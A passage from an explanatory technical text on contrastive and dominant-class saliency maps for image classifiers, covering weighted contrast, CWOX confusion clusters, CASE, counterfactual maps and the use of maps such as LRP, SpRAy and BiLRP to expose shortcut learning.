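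Mean contrast works poorly when there are many classes. On a collection of 200 bird species, each rival gets a weight of only 1/199, and Wang and Wang found that the resulting maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps. Gu and colleagues built contrastive relevance propagation to fix the nearly identical maps they had found with LRP. One version spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes, propagates it back to the pixels and subtracts the result from the target's own map. The other reverses the signs of the target's last-layer weights instead. Both separated a zebra from an elephant in the same photograph, but Gu and colleagues concede that the maps for similar classes remained similar. The large number of classes probably explains this weakness too.

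Max contrast has the opposite problem, since it compares each class with only one rival. The maps of the two leading classes are therefore exact opposites, as the rows for A and B show. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, a bird's head supported both the leading class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more. Max contrast did not show this because it compared the ani only with the second-place class.

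For a dominant-class map, it is safest to take the colours from the ordinary scores and use contrast for the brightness or for a separate picture. Mean contrast never changes which class comes first at a location, but weighted contrast can. With $m = \sum_s p_s R_s$, the average score weighted by the classes' probabilities, it equals

$$\frac{R_t - m}{1 - p_t}$$

The denominator is smaller for more probable classes, which scales up their scores. Suppose that 0.9 points of B's score move from location 4 to location 1, leaving all the logits unchanged. A still has the higher score at location 1, 2 against 1.9, but weighted contrast gives A 0.33 and B 0.35, so the map would show that location in B's colour.

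### Why tracing from the probability gives the same map

For gradient methods, weighted contrast can be computed in a single backward pass, without a separate map for every class. Wang and Wang proved that weighted contrast gives the same map, up to a positive factor, as backpropagating from the class's probability instead of its logit.

The proof uses the derivatives of the softmax. When a class's own logit rises, its probability rises at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$. When a rival's logit rises, the probability falls at the rate $p_t p_s$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is therefore

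$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t} p_t p_s \nabla z_s = p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\nabla z_s\Big]$$

The fraction $p_s/(1-p_t)$ equals $\alpha_s$, so the square brackets contain the weighted contrast of the gradients. The result also holds for any method that is linear in the gradient, such as gradient times input, or Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. It fails if the method takes absolute values or drops negative values before subtracting. It also does not hold in general for integrated gradients, because the probabilities, and therefore the weights, change along the path from the baseline to the image.

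In the example, the factor for B is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, so 5.78 becomes 1.36. The factor differs between classes, so such maps need rescaling before comparison.

The same algebra helps interpret the method of Prabhushankar and colleagues. To explain why a network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo, they backpropagate the training loss for flamingo, $-\log p_Q$, where $Q$ is the rival class. Its gradient is the weighted contrast for flamingo with the sign reversed, multiplied by $1-p_Q$. The map therefore shows what counts against flamingo relative to all the other classes together, in this case the spoonbill's neck. It approximates a direct comparison of the two birds only when spoonbill has nearly all the remaining probability.

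Gupta and Arora had already tried gradients of the softmax outputs in 2019, and reported in a footnote that the idea "did not yield good methods". They gave no details, but their result may not conflict with Wang and Wang's. Gupta and Arora drew pixel-level maps, where, according to Wang and Wang, the input image dominates so much that changing the method makes almost no visible difference. Wang and Wang show clear differences in heatmaps computed at the last feature maps instead.

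### Albatross or fulmar?

Wang and Wang illustrate their method with a photograph of a seabird. The network gave the photograph a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross, and the ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both classes highlighted the bird. They blurred every region with a negative score for albatross in the ordinary map. If the map accurately showed what separates the two classes, albatross should have become more probable, but its probability fell below 0.05. When they did the same with the contrastive map, the probability of albatross rose to 0.835 and that of fulmar fell to 0.002.

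*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the experiment with a VGG-16 network on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. It used only images in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, and measured that class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. This share averaged 0.288 before any blurring.

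| Regions of the second class's map left sharp | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With the ordinary map, the second class's share rose whichever regions stayed sharp. Much of its rise to 0.461 may therefore come from damaging the image, which tends to lower the network's confidence in its first choice. With the contrastive map, the positive and negative regions moved the share in opposite directions, as they should. The original figures followed the same pattern, with 0.406 and 0.776 for the positive regions. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so the difference doesn't come from one map having larger negative areas.

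A test on nine networks also confirmed that raising a class's logit is different from raising its probability. The test changed the pixels of ImageNet images very slightly in the direction of each kind of gradient map. Ordinary and mean-contrast gradients raised the target class's logit, while max and weighted contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy.

Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce some of the results. Their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, which contradicts Wang and Wang's statement that ordinary maps have much more positive area than negative. Eriksson and colleagues suspect the plotting methods differed, but Wang and Wang did not describe theirs. They also found an error in the equation for changing the pixels, and learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on those changes had been 0.003, not 0.001 as published. The seabird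 in the opening figure was also mislabeled.

Eriksson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the results partly follow from how the map and the tests are designed. The contrastive map comes from the probability, and the tests measure changes in probability, so it has an advantage over a map that comes from the logit. The blurring test still shows that the map finds regions whose removal shifts the balance between two classes, but it can't show that these regions are the best explanation in any other sense.

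The benefit also nearly disappears when one class dominates. On bird images whose second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, blurring everything outside the positive regions gave the leading class a share of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many weak rivals then largely cancel each other out in the subtraction, and that the dominant class tends to have larger gradients. Contrast could still help someone compare a confident wrong answer with the correct class.

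Most of the Grad-CAM maps that Eriksson and colleagues drew for a vision transformer made no sense, with or without contrast, probably because its later layers mix information from distant patches. A method that follows attention back through the layers did better. For a dish for which the network's candidate classes were pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for the first class and the rice for the second, and contrast added detail to the maps.

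### Confusion clusters

Weighted contrast can still emphasize the wrong competing classes when a picture contains several objects. In the cello photograph, the classes other than cello have a combined probability of 0.161. Violin accounts for only 13% of this, while the guitars and the banjo account for 78%. A contrastive map for cello would therefore mostly compare the instrument on the right with the one on the left, which barely explains why the network gave cello a higher probability than violin.

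Xie and colleagues separate competing classes with a method called contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX). It sorts the leading classes into confusion clusters, which are groups of classes that compete for the same object. It then compares the clusters with each other, followed by the classes within each cluster.

#### Finding the clusters

Xie and colleagues grouped classes that often appear together near the top of the network's output. A network that has trouble distinguishing rabbits from hares, for example, will often rank both classes highly for the same image. To form the clusters, they ran the network on its training images, treated each list of leading classes as a short document, and applied a method for finding topics in text. They do this once per network, so for a new image CWOX only has to look up which of the leading classes share a cluster. They had first considered grouping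 classes whose heatmaps overlap, but couldn't find an overlap threshold that worked in all cases.

The clusters capture similarities that WordNet misses, such as the one between screwdriver and syringe. But they also group classes that look nothing alike, such as computer mouse and keyboard, because the two objects often appear in the same photographs. CWOX treats mouse and keyboard as one composite object in the first stage and separates them in the second.

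#### The two stages

CWOX treats a cluster $C$ as a single class whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities and whose logit is

$$z_C = \log \sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c}$$

Any heatmap method that works for a class can therefore also produce a map $H_C$ for a cluster. Writing $H_{\text{rest}}$ for the map of all other clusters combined and $H_{C\setminus c}$ for the map of the other classes in the same cluster, the two stages are

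$$\hat H_C = \mathrm{ReLU}(H_C - H_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \hat H_c = \mathrm{supp}(\hat H_C)\times \mathrm{ReLU}(H_c - H_{C\setminus c})$$

The term $\mathrm{supp}(\hat H_C)$ is 1 where the cluster's own contrastive map is positive and 0 elsewhere, so it restricts the second stage to regions that support the cluster.

For a method that is linear in the gradient, the second subtraction is the same as weighted contrast with the rivals restricted to one cluster. This is because the gradient of $z_C$ is the average of the cluster members' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. In the cello photograph, restricting the rivals this way raises violin's weight from 13% to 100%.

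The first stage places the cluster with the cello and violin on the right of the picture and the cluster with the guitars and the banjo on the left. Within the cello and violin cluster, the bottom of the instrument's body favors cello and the middle of the strings favors violin. This is plausible, since cellos have large bodies and the strings of the two instruments look alike.

Restricting the second stage to the cluster's region omits evidence from outside it. In the earlier example of the husky on a sofa, husky leads wolf by 1 point at all four locations. The first stage keeps only the face, because sofa scores higher elsewhere, so the second stage shows husky's lead only on the face. But three quarters of the difference between the husky and wolf logits comes from outside the face. A network that distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background would therefore appear to rely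 on the face alone. Printing the unrestricted difference beside the second-stage map would reveal the background's contribution.

A dominant-class map could use the same two steps. The main picture would give each cluster one colour, and a second picture would show the classes within a chosen cluster. This would cover many of the thousand classes with few colours, and the second picture would separate the closely competing classes that the main one merges.

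#### Deletion results

To test the maps, Xie and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their scores and tracked the contrastive score

$$s = P(c)\,\big(1 - P(C\setminus c)\big)$$

which falls when class $c$ becomes less probable or its rivals in the cluster become more probable. They summarised the result in two ways. One is the area under the curve of $s$ as pixels disappear, which should be small. The other is the total drop in $s$, with a penalty for maps that highlight a large area, which should be large.

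The CWOX paper compared its method with separate maps for each class and with two one-stage methods that contrast each class with all the other leading classes at once. One of these subtracts the competing classes' map from the class's own map. The other multiplies the class's map by an inverted version of the competing classes' map, a rule from *SCOUT* (2020). *SCOUT* had reported better results than the leading method of its time, at 50 to 1,000 times the speed. The table shows averages over 10,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM.

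| Method | Area under curve (× 0.001, lower is better) | Penalised drop (× 0.01, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maps | 7.54 | 6.84 |
| One stage, subtraction | 7.19 | 7.01 |
| One stage, multiplication (*SCOUT*) | 7.68 | 5.22 |
| Two stages (CWOX) | 5.78 | 8.21 |

CWOX also came first with GoogLeNet and with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. For cello against violin, CWOX highlighted 2,377 pixels, compared with 12,402 for the separate map. Deleting the larger area eventually reduced the contrastive score more, but meant removing about five times as many pixels.

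The test favours CWOX to some extent, because it measures how well a map separates a class from the others in its cluster, which is what CWOX's second stage is designed to do. The one-stage methods compare the class with a wider set of rivals. Elisha and colleagues also object to multiplying the two probabilities, and measure the difference between them instead. If violin starts at 0.021, the factor $1-P$ is already 0.979, so the product mostly measures whether cello becomes less probable, as an ordinary deletion test would. Deletion also creates images unlike any the network was trained on, which is a problem for all tests of this kind.

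Elisha and colleagues found that, by their own measures, maps that compare a class with one rival score higher than maps that compare it with a group of rivals. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, adapted versions of Grad-CAM scored 22.64 against one rival and 4.52 against a group. They suggest that one rival is easier to separate than many. But the group formula averages the rise in probability over all members, so a large rise for one of ten rivals adds only a tenth of its size to the average. This averaging may explain part of the gap.

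#### Can people match the maps to the classes?

Xie and colleagues also tested the maps on 120 students, half of them postgraduates on a machine learning course and half first-year undergraduates with no experience of training deep networks. Each student saw an image, the names of two easily confused classes and the two heatmaps, and had to match each heatmap to its class. Guessing would be right half the time. Each student saw heatmaps from only one of three methods, so each method was tested on about 20 students from each group.

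| | Separate maps | One stage (*SCOUT* rule) | Two stages (CWOX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Accuracy, undergraduates | 40% | 51% | 75% |
| Confidence out of 5, postgraduates | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Confidence out of 5, undergraduates | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

With separate maps, the students did no better than chance, and their low confidence suggests that they were aware of this. CWOX raised accuracy and confidence by a wide margin. However, Xie and colleagues restricted the choice of images and used their own clusters to pick the pairs of classes, which may have favored CWOX.

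The task also favors maps that agree with common sense. In one example, the CWOX map for "ambulance" highlights a red cross and the map for "police van" does not. A student can match these maps to their classes without knowing anything about the network. If the network had instead relied on an odd background detail, an accurate map would have been harder to match. The study therefore shows that people can tell the maps of competing classes apart, which is necessary for a useful explanation but doesn't establish that the maps are faithful.

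### Other ways to compare rivals

Gupta and Arora's own method comes closest to a dominant-class map. They compute gradient times input for every class and compare the classes at each pixel. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if it is the highest of all classes at that pixel, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. In the four-location example, B would keep only its 6 at location 4. For positive scores, the result is a dominant-class map that shows only the chosen class's colour.

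They argue that this competition shouldn't erase too much, since each class concentrates its evidence on few pixels. If two classes each rely on 20% of the image, their areas should overlap on only about 4% of it. That calculation assumes that the two areas are unrelated, which is least true of similar classes such as husky and wolf. Where two classes rely on the same pixels, the class with the higher score keeps all of it, even if the difference is tiny, whereas subtraction would leave only the difference.

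*CASE* works on gradients instead of finished maps. It averages the gradients of the three classes most often confused with the target, then removes the component of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. For example, if the target's gradient for two features is (3, 1) and the average is (2, 0), subtraction would leave (1, 1), but *CASE* leaves (0, 1). The target's larger gradient on the first feature disappears because the average lies along that feature. When a class scores highest mainly because it has more of a feature it shares with its rivals, its map may therefore omit that feature.

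In tests on four networks, *CASE* was the only one of six methods that consistently separated the maps of the two leading classes. Separation also depended on the layer. On DenseNet-201, all six methods separated the classes at the last convolutional layer, but four failed at the normalisation layer just after it. Better separation didn't always mean finding the most influential pixels. On VGG-19, hiding the top 5% of the *CASE* map reduced the network's confidence by 0.132, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM. Features that two classes share can strongly affect the network's confidence without distinguishing one class from the other.

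Gu and colleagues' results also show that a map can find influential regions without separating the classes. They covered a small patch at the highest point of each map and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell. On VGG-16, it fell by 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation and by 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. The drop was largest for guided backpropagation, at 0.448, although its maps barely depend on the class.

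Counterfactual saliency maps compare two versions of an image instead of two classes on one image. In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) start with a photograph that the network classifies as, for example, a hummingbird. They make small changes to it that lower the hummingbird logit and raise the nightingale logit while keeping the others as steady as possible. They then compute a Grad-CAM map for nightingale, without the ReLU, on both versions. Regions whose scores rise after the changes form a negative map, which shows what would favour nightingale, and regions whose scores fall form a positive map, which shows what favours hummingbird.

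This tests what it would take to change the network's answer, which subtracting two maps of the original image can't do. But it needs a new search for every pair of classes, so it suits a single close comparison better than a map of many classes. The search uses the kind of algorithm that researchers use to fool networks with changes too small for people to notice. A highlighted region may therefore be a place where the network is easy to mislead but no visible feature distinguishes a hummingbird from a nightingale.

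## Reading the map: right and wrong predictions

A dominant-class map should appear beside the network's top classes, their probabilities and, if known, the true class. A reader can then compare the colours with the prediction and guess why the network was right or wrong. Most colour patterns have more than one possible cause, so the table pairs each likely explanation with an alternative to rule out.

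| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right region has the wrong class's colour | The network found the object but took its features for those of another class | The classes' scores are on different scales, or the projection to pixels changed the winner | Compare the two classes in the last grid, before projection |
| The background has the predicted class's colour | The network relies on the setting or on a mark in the picture | The background cells also draw on the object | Change the background and keep the object, then do the reverse |
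| Two objects have different colours | Each object supports its own class | One class has hardly any support and wins only where the other has even less | Cover each object in turn and record both logits |
| One object has the colours of several similar classes | Different parts favour different classes | The scores are almost tied, so tiny disturbances decide the colours | Print the lead over the runner-up, and shift the image by a few pixels |
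| A small bright patch has the predicted class's colour and other classes cover the rest | Strong local evidence outweighs weak evidence over a large area | The predicted class comes a steady second elsewhere, and the patch adds little | Add up each class's scores inside and outside the patch |

### The right region, the wrong class

The clearest examples come from the ten-breed dog network that Kumar and colleagues trained. In the Chihuahuas it classified correctly, the strongest evidence came from the structure of the face. In one Chihuahua photograph that it misclassified as a Shih-Tzu, the heatmap for "Chihuahua" still lay on the face, but the CLEAR map shows that Shih-Tzu scored higher there. The network misclassified a Rhodesian Ridgeback in the same way. It normally recognised this breed by its face and ears, but in this case those features gave more support to Afghan Hound.

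Each logit is an average of cell scores, so the network can only prefer Shih-Tzu to Chihuahua if Shih-Tzu scores higher in at least one cell. Because every such error must involve a cell like this, finding one explains less than it seems to. The map is useful because it shows where the wrong class scores higher. If that is on the face, someone trying to fix the network should look at how the training pictures show the faces of the two breeds. A problem in the background would need a different remedy.

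Even the location needs checking, because CLEAR's projection can favour a class whose filter has larger weights. A comparison of the two breeds' grids in the last layer would settle this, but Kumar and colleagues don't report one. The network was also weak. It classified 58.74% of the test images correctly with only ten breeds, while the best result on all 120 breeds was 68%.

The digit networks were more accurate, at 99.26% on MNIST and 92.6% on the Street View house numbers. The misread MNIST zero described earlier, whose curves supported 5, follows the same pattern as the Chihuahua. The misread house-number zero is less clear. Its strong responses belonged to classes other than 0, but Kumar and colleagues don't single out one of them.

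They also drew CLEAR maps for the three digits they had used to illustrate decision ambiguity. In the first two, most of the highlighted region has the colour of the network's answer, which is 3 for the first digit and 2 for the second. The third map is more useful because it shows which competing class is dominant in the area that was plain green in the heatmap. Most of that area now has the colour of 3, the network's answer.

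For each digit, Kumar and colleagues print one correctly classified image and one misclassified image from each collection. They describe the MNIST examples as randomly chosen. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 99.26% means 74 errors. The paper shows ten of them, which is a reasonable sample. But the house-number network made more than 1,900 errors on its 26,032 test images, and ten pictures give little evidence of how common each pattern is.

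### Evidence beside the object

In one of the house-number images, the prediction was right but the evidence looked wrong. These images are small crops from photographs of buildings, so they often show neighbouring digits. The network correctly answered 9 with high confidence, although the heatmap for 9 was bright on a neighbouring 1. The CLEAR map gave most of the highlighted area the colour of 9, including the part on the 1.

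The network may have counted the 1 as part of the 9, perhaps because both have an upright stroke. But each cell in this network's last grid draws on nearly the whole picture, so a cell over the 1 can also respond to the 9 next to it. One could test these explanations by painting over the 1 to see whether the logit for 9 falls, then restoring the 1 and painting over the 9. Kumar and colleagues don't describe such a test for this image.

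Changing the scene can serve the same purpose. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One is a deep network. The other uses Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small edge patterns in different parts of the picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

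For boats, most of the older classifier's evidence came from the water at the bottom of the picture, while most of the deep network's came from the boat's outline. When both were tested on a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for "boat" in the deep network, but the older classifier had strong evidence against "boat" and classified the picture as "aeroplane". This makes it much more likely that the water itself influenced the older classifier.

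Lapuschkin and colleagues also measured reliance on the surroundings with a ratio:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive score outside the object's box}}{\text{average positive score inside the object's box}}$$

The box ratio, computed for each image and averaged over each class, compares the evidence outside an object's bounding box with the evidence inside it. A value of 0.25 means that a positively scored pixel outside the box carries, on average, a quarter as much evidence as one inside. The ratio was low for most of the deep network's classes, but higher for chairs, dining tables and sofas. These objects often appear in the same photograph, so a network can learn to treat a table as evidence for a chair. Large receptive fields are a problem for box ratios too, because the ratios count scores by where the map places them.

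### Several colours in one picture

A map is easiest to believe when it shows two objects in two colours, because it matches what a person sees. In a room full of furniture, however, it can mislead by giving a table the colour for "chair". The argmax can also colour an object that provided hardly any evidence for its class.

Covering each object in turn is a good check if the reader looks at logits instead of probabilities. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" both have a logit of 3, and no other class matters. Covering the dog lowers the "dog" logit to 1 and leaves the "cat" logit at 3. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.88, which could suggest that the dog had been evidence against "cat", but the unchanged logit shows that the evidence for "cat" stayed the same.

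When one object contains the colours of several similar classes, the prediction may not be among them. Here is a made-up example with two locations on one dog's head:

| | Ears | Muzzle | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| Shih-Tzu | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| Papillon | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

The network predicts Papillon, but that breed's colour appears nowhere on the map because it came second in every region. The map shows Chihuahua on the ears and Shih-Tzu on the muzzle, so a reader would think those two breeds were the main candidates. Each region's top class leads by a wide margin, so noise isn't the problem, and only the list of leading classes would correct this mistake.

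### A small bright patch

A small patch of strong evidence can outweigh weaker evidence across the rest of the picture, as in the earlier example with four locations. If a single rival leads at every location outside the patch, and the scores average to the logits, the predicted class must have gained its advantage over that rival inside the patch. This doesn't follow when several rivals share the rest of the image. The predicted class may then have won as Papillon did, by coming second everywhere, and might have won without the patch.

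It also fails for CLEAR's finished maps, whose pixel scores don't add up to the logits, so the sums have to come from the last grid.

### CLEAR for retinas and share prices

Kumar, Taylor and Wong (2017), in *Discovery Radiomics with CLEAR-DR*, applied the method to diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Clinicians had graded the 53,354 photographs as negative, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The team built a small convolutional network that ends in one map per grade, trained it on 90% of the images and tested it on the other 10%. The network graded 73.2% of the test images correctly.

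That is about what a program would score by answering "negative" every time. In the collection they used, 73.3% of the labelled training photographs show no retinopathy, according to *Enhancing Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Accuracy through Dual Attention Mechanism in Deep Learning* (2025). *Advances in Classifying the Stages of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the largest grade makes up 73.7% of the full collection of 88,702 images. The network did not always give the same answer, since the CLEAR-DR paper shows a correctly classified example of every grade. But without the accuracy for each grade, it is unclear how well the network recognised disease.

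The number of images is also odd. Kumar and colleagues say they used only right eyes, but *Identifying the key components in ResNet-50 for diabetic retinopathy grading* (2021) reports 44,351 patients in the collection. It can therefore include at most 44,351 right eyes, about 9,000 fewer than Kumar and colleagues' total.

The evidence for the maps consists of selected pictures, some correctly graded and some not. In a healthy eye, the map showed the strongest evidence on the blood vessels near the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Kumar adds in the later doctoral thesis that the map highlighted exudates, which are deposits left by leaking vessels, in a proliferative case, and the macula in a moderate case. The macula is the centre of sharp vision, not a sign of disease.

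The 2017 paper describes a mild case in which the network located the abnormality but wrongly graded it as proliferative disease. The thesis describes a normal eye in which the network identified nerves around the disc as abnormalities and again predicted "proliferative". Both maps would show a patch in the colour for "proliferative", so only someone who knows what a retina looks like could tell which mistake the network had made.

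Kumar and colleagues claim a "direct correlation" between the highlighted regions and the landmarks that clinicians use, but report no measure of it, and no clinician marked the images for comparison. The thesis argues that a clinician shown the misgraded normal eye would reject the evidence "right away", which is plausible but untested. A clinician grades an eye as healthy because no part of it shows disease, so even a better map could not locate the reason in a single region.

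The evidence for the financial version is even weaker. Kumar, Taylor and Wong (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI with CLEAR-Trade*, trained a network to predict from 30 days of prices and trading volumes whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall the next day. It was right 61.22% of the time. In the paper's examples, correct predictions relied mainly on the last four days, while wrong ones relied on data about three weeks old and on trading volume. The test set was small, a tenth of three years of data, or about 75 trading days. The paper also doesn't report how often the index rose, so the network's accuracy can't be compared with that of a program that always predicted a rise.

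### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the correct label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers often call relying on one the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Maps of evidence have been most useful for finding shortcuts, because accuracy on pictures similar to the training ones can't reveal them.

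In the standard example, which also involves horses, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the older of their two classifiers took most of its evidence for some horse photographs from the lower left corner, where a source tag named the copyright holder. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. On horses, the older classifier scored 80.45% for average precision and the deep network 81.60%, so their scores did not show that they worked differently.

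Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse. It also classified a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which only suggested what to test.

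Going through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the team also built a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It computes an LRP map for every picture of a class, groups similar maps by computer, and leaves a person to inspect the groups. For horses it found four:

- a horse and its rider
- a tag in an upright picture
- a tag in a wide picture
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

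SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". The team had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

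Deep networks can also learn the horse tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) tested this with a VGG-16 trained on the same collection. The method draws many maps, each from a slightly different version of the network's weights, and then shows a low percentile of the scores at each pixel. A pixel therefore stays bright only if it scores high in nearly all of the maps. The tag stayed bright for "horse".

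### What the class colours would add

For a tagged horse photograph, a dominant-class map would add little to the ordinary heatmap for "horse", which already highlights the tag. It would help more with a tagged car photograph that the classifier still labels "car". The "car" heatmap would probably not highlight the tag, and users would be unlikely to check the "horse" heatmap. A dominant-class map could show the car in one colour and the tagged corner in the colour for "horse", revealing the shortcut before it caused an error.

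It could do so only if the scores were comparable. The older classifier consists of 20 separate models, one for each kind of object, and a score of 2 from the horse model may not mean the same as a 2 from the car model. The tag would also have to support "horse" more than any other class.

Colours can also help separate a shortcut from an artefact of the map. *Does predictive accuracy reflect anatomical attention in CVM staging?* examines networks that judge skeletal maturity from the neck vertebrae on X-rays, and reports that the maps often highlighted rulers and bands of light at the edge of the image, whether or not the classification was correct. If the ruler had the colour of the same stage in every X-ray, the network had probably learned to associate the ruler with that stage. If it always took the colour of the predicted stage, the score might well have spread there from elsewhere.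 One of the two networks would first need a different method, because the study used attention rollout for it, which produces the same map for every class.

### Shortcuts in foundation models

Foundation models learn general-purpose features from huge image collections, usually without class labels. Other developers then build classifiers on those features, so a shortcut in the features can affect many classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts by examining why a model treats two images as similar.

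A model of this kind turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi_1(x), \Phi_2(x), \dots$, and the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, splits this similarity between pairs of locations:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

For each number $k$, the method computes one LRP map per image and multiplies every score in the first map by every score in the second (written $\otimes$). A high result for a pair of locations means that the two together increased the similarity the model computed between the images.

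The first case used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues built a classifier on its features to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images came from a large hospital collection with no COVID-19 cases and a smaller public collection with both positive and negative cases. Overall accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier made no errors on the hospital images, but its accuracy on the public collection was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images there. BiLRP maps showed that the model represented positive X-rays as similar because of written notes on them. This is a plausible reason for the false positives, but their rate is uncertain because the test set contained only 25 negative images from the public collection, ten of which were wrongly flagged.

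The team found something similar in CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text. CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. A classifier for eight kinds of truck, built on CLIP's features, was 85.0% accurate on the original pictures but 80.5% accurate after the team added the logo to all of them. Removing the internal feature maps that responded most to text raised accuracy on the pictures with logos to 85.0%, with no loss on the originals. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself, and the logo barely affected them.

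In photographs of people with fish, all three models responded to the people and not to the fish, much as BagNets used an angler's fingers as evidence for tench. On pictures that included people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, but only from 86.2% to 84.2% for a standard supervised network.

BiLRP explains similarity, which has no class, so a dominant-class map requires adding a classifier. A map of the truck classifier could then show which kind of truck the logo supports. If the logo on a picture of a fire engine had the colour for "garbage truck", a developer would know which mistake to expect. A map for "fire engine" alone would show at most that the logo didn't support that class.

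### Several shortcuts in one collection

Research from 2026 has moved from single striking pictures to patterns that recur across a collection of images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) deliberately built shortcuts into the training data. In one of their five collections, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They chose the training images so that 90% of those with fluid came from women and 90% of those without came from men. A ResNet-50 trained on these images was 41 percentage points less accurate on its worst group of patients than on its best. With balanced training data, the gap was 12 points.

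To find the regions responsible, they trained two more networks on balanced data, one to detect fluid and one to recognise the patient's sex. For each image they ranked the regions by importance in all three networks. Let $u$ be the ranking from the network under suspicion, $v$ the one from the network for sex, and $w$ the one from the balanced network for fluid. The shortcut score is

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

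where $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ that a linear fit on $w$ can't explain, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high score means that the suspect network and the network for sex favour the same places for reasons that the task doesn't account for. On the chest X-rays, these places lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the evidence for the task lay on the lungs.

The team then grouped images with similar maps. In one collection of faces, the network's task was to recognise blond hair. It misclassified nine of the ten images most typical of one group. Of these ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. Blond men were rare in the training data. An average over the whole collection could have hidden this group.

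Achara and colleagues also covered an eighth of each image to test whether the regions mattered. Covering task-relevant regions generally reduced accuracy more than covering random ones. Covering shortcut regions had a weaker and less consistent effect. They caution that such tests aren't conclusive, partly because a masked image differs from those the network learned from. Their shortcut maps show only where two networks agree, but a dominant-class map could also show which answer each region supports. If the network had learned the planned shortcut, that map should show the breast shadow in the colour for "fluid".

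A map shows which image region is linked to a class, but it doesn't name the feature the classifier is responding to. *UNBOX* (2026) instead searches for text descriptions that a classifier responds to strongly. It found that one classifier associated "daisy" with the surrounding vegetation and "space bar" with typing at a keyboard.

Planting a shortcut in the training data makes it possible to test a map, because the region it should highlight is known in advance. *Introduction to Computer Vision* suggests adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every training picture of a car, but not to those of cats, then counting how often the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside that square. The textbook finds that Grad-CAM can highlight the corner even in test images without the square. A dominant-class map allows a stricter test. If the square is added to a picture of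 a cat, the map should colour the corner as "car" and the animal as "cat".

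## Testing whether the map follows the network's evidence

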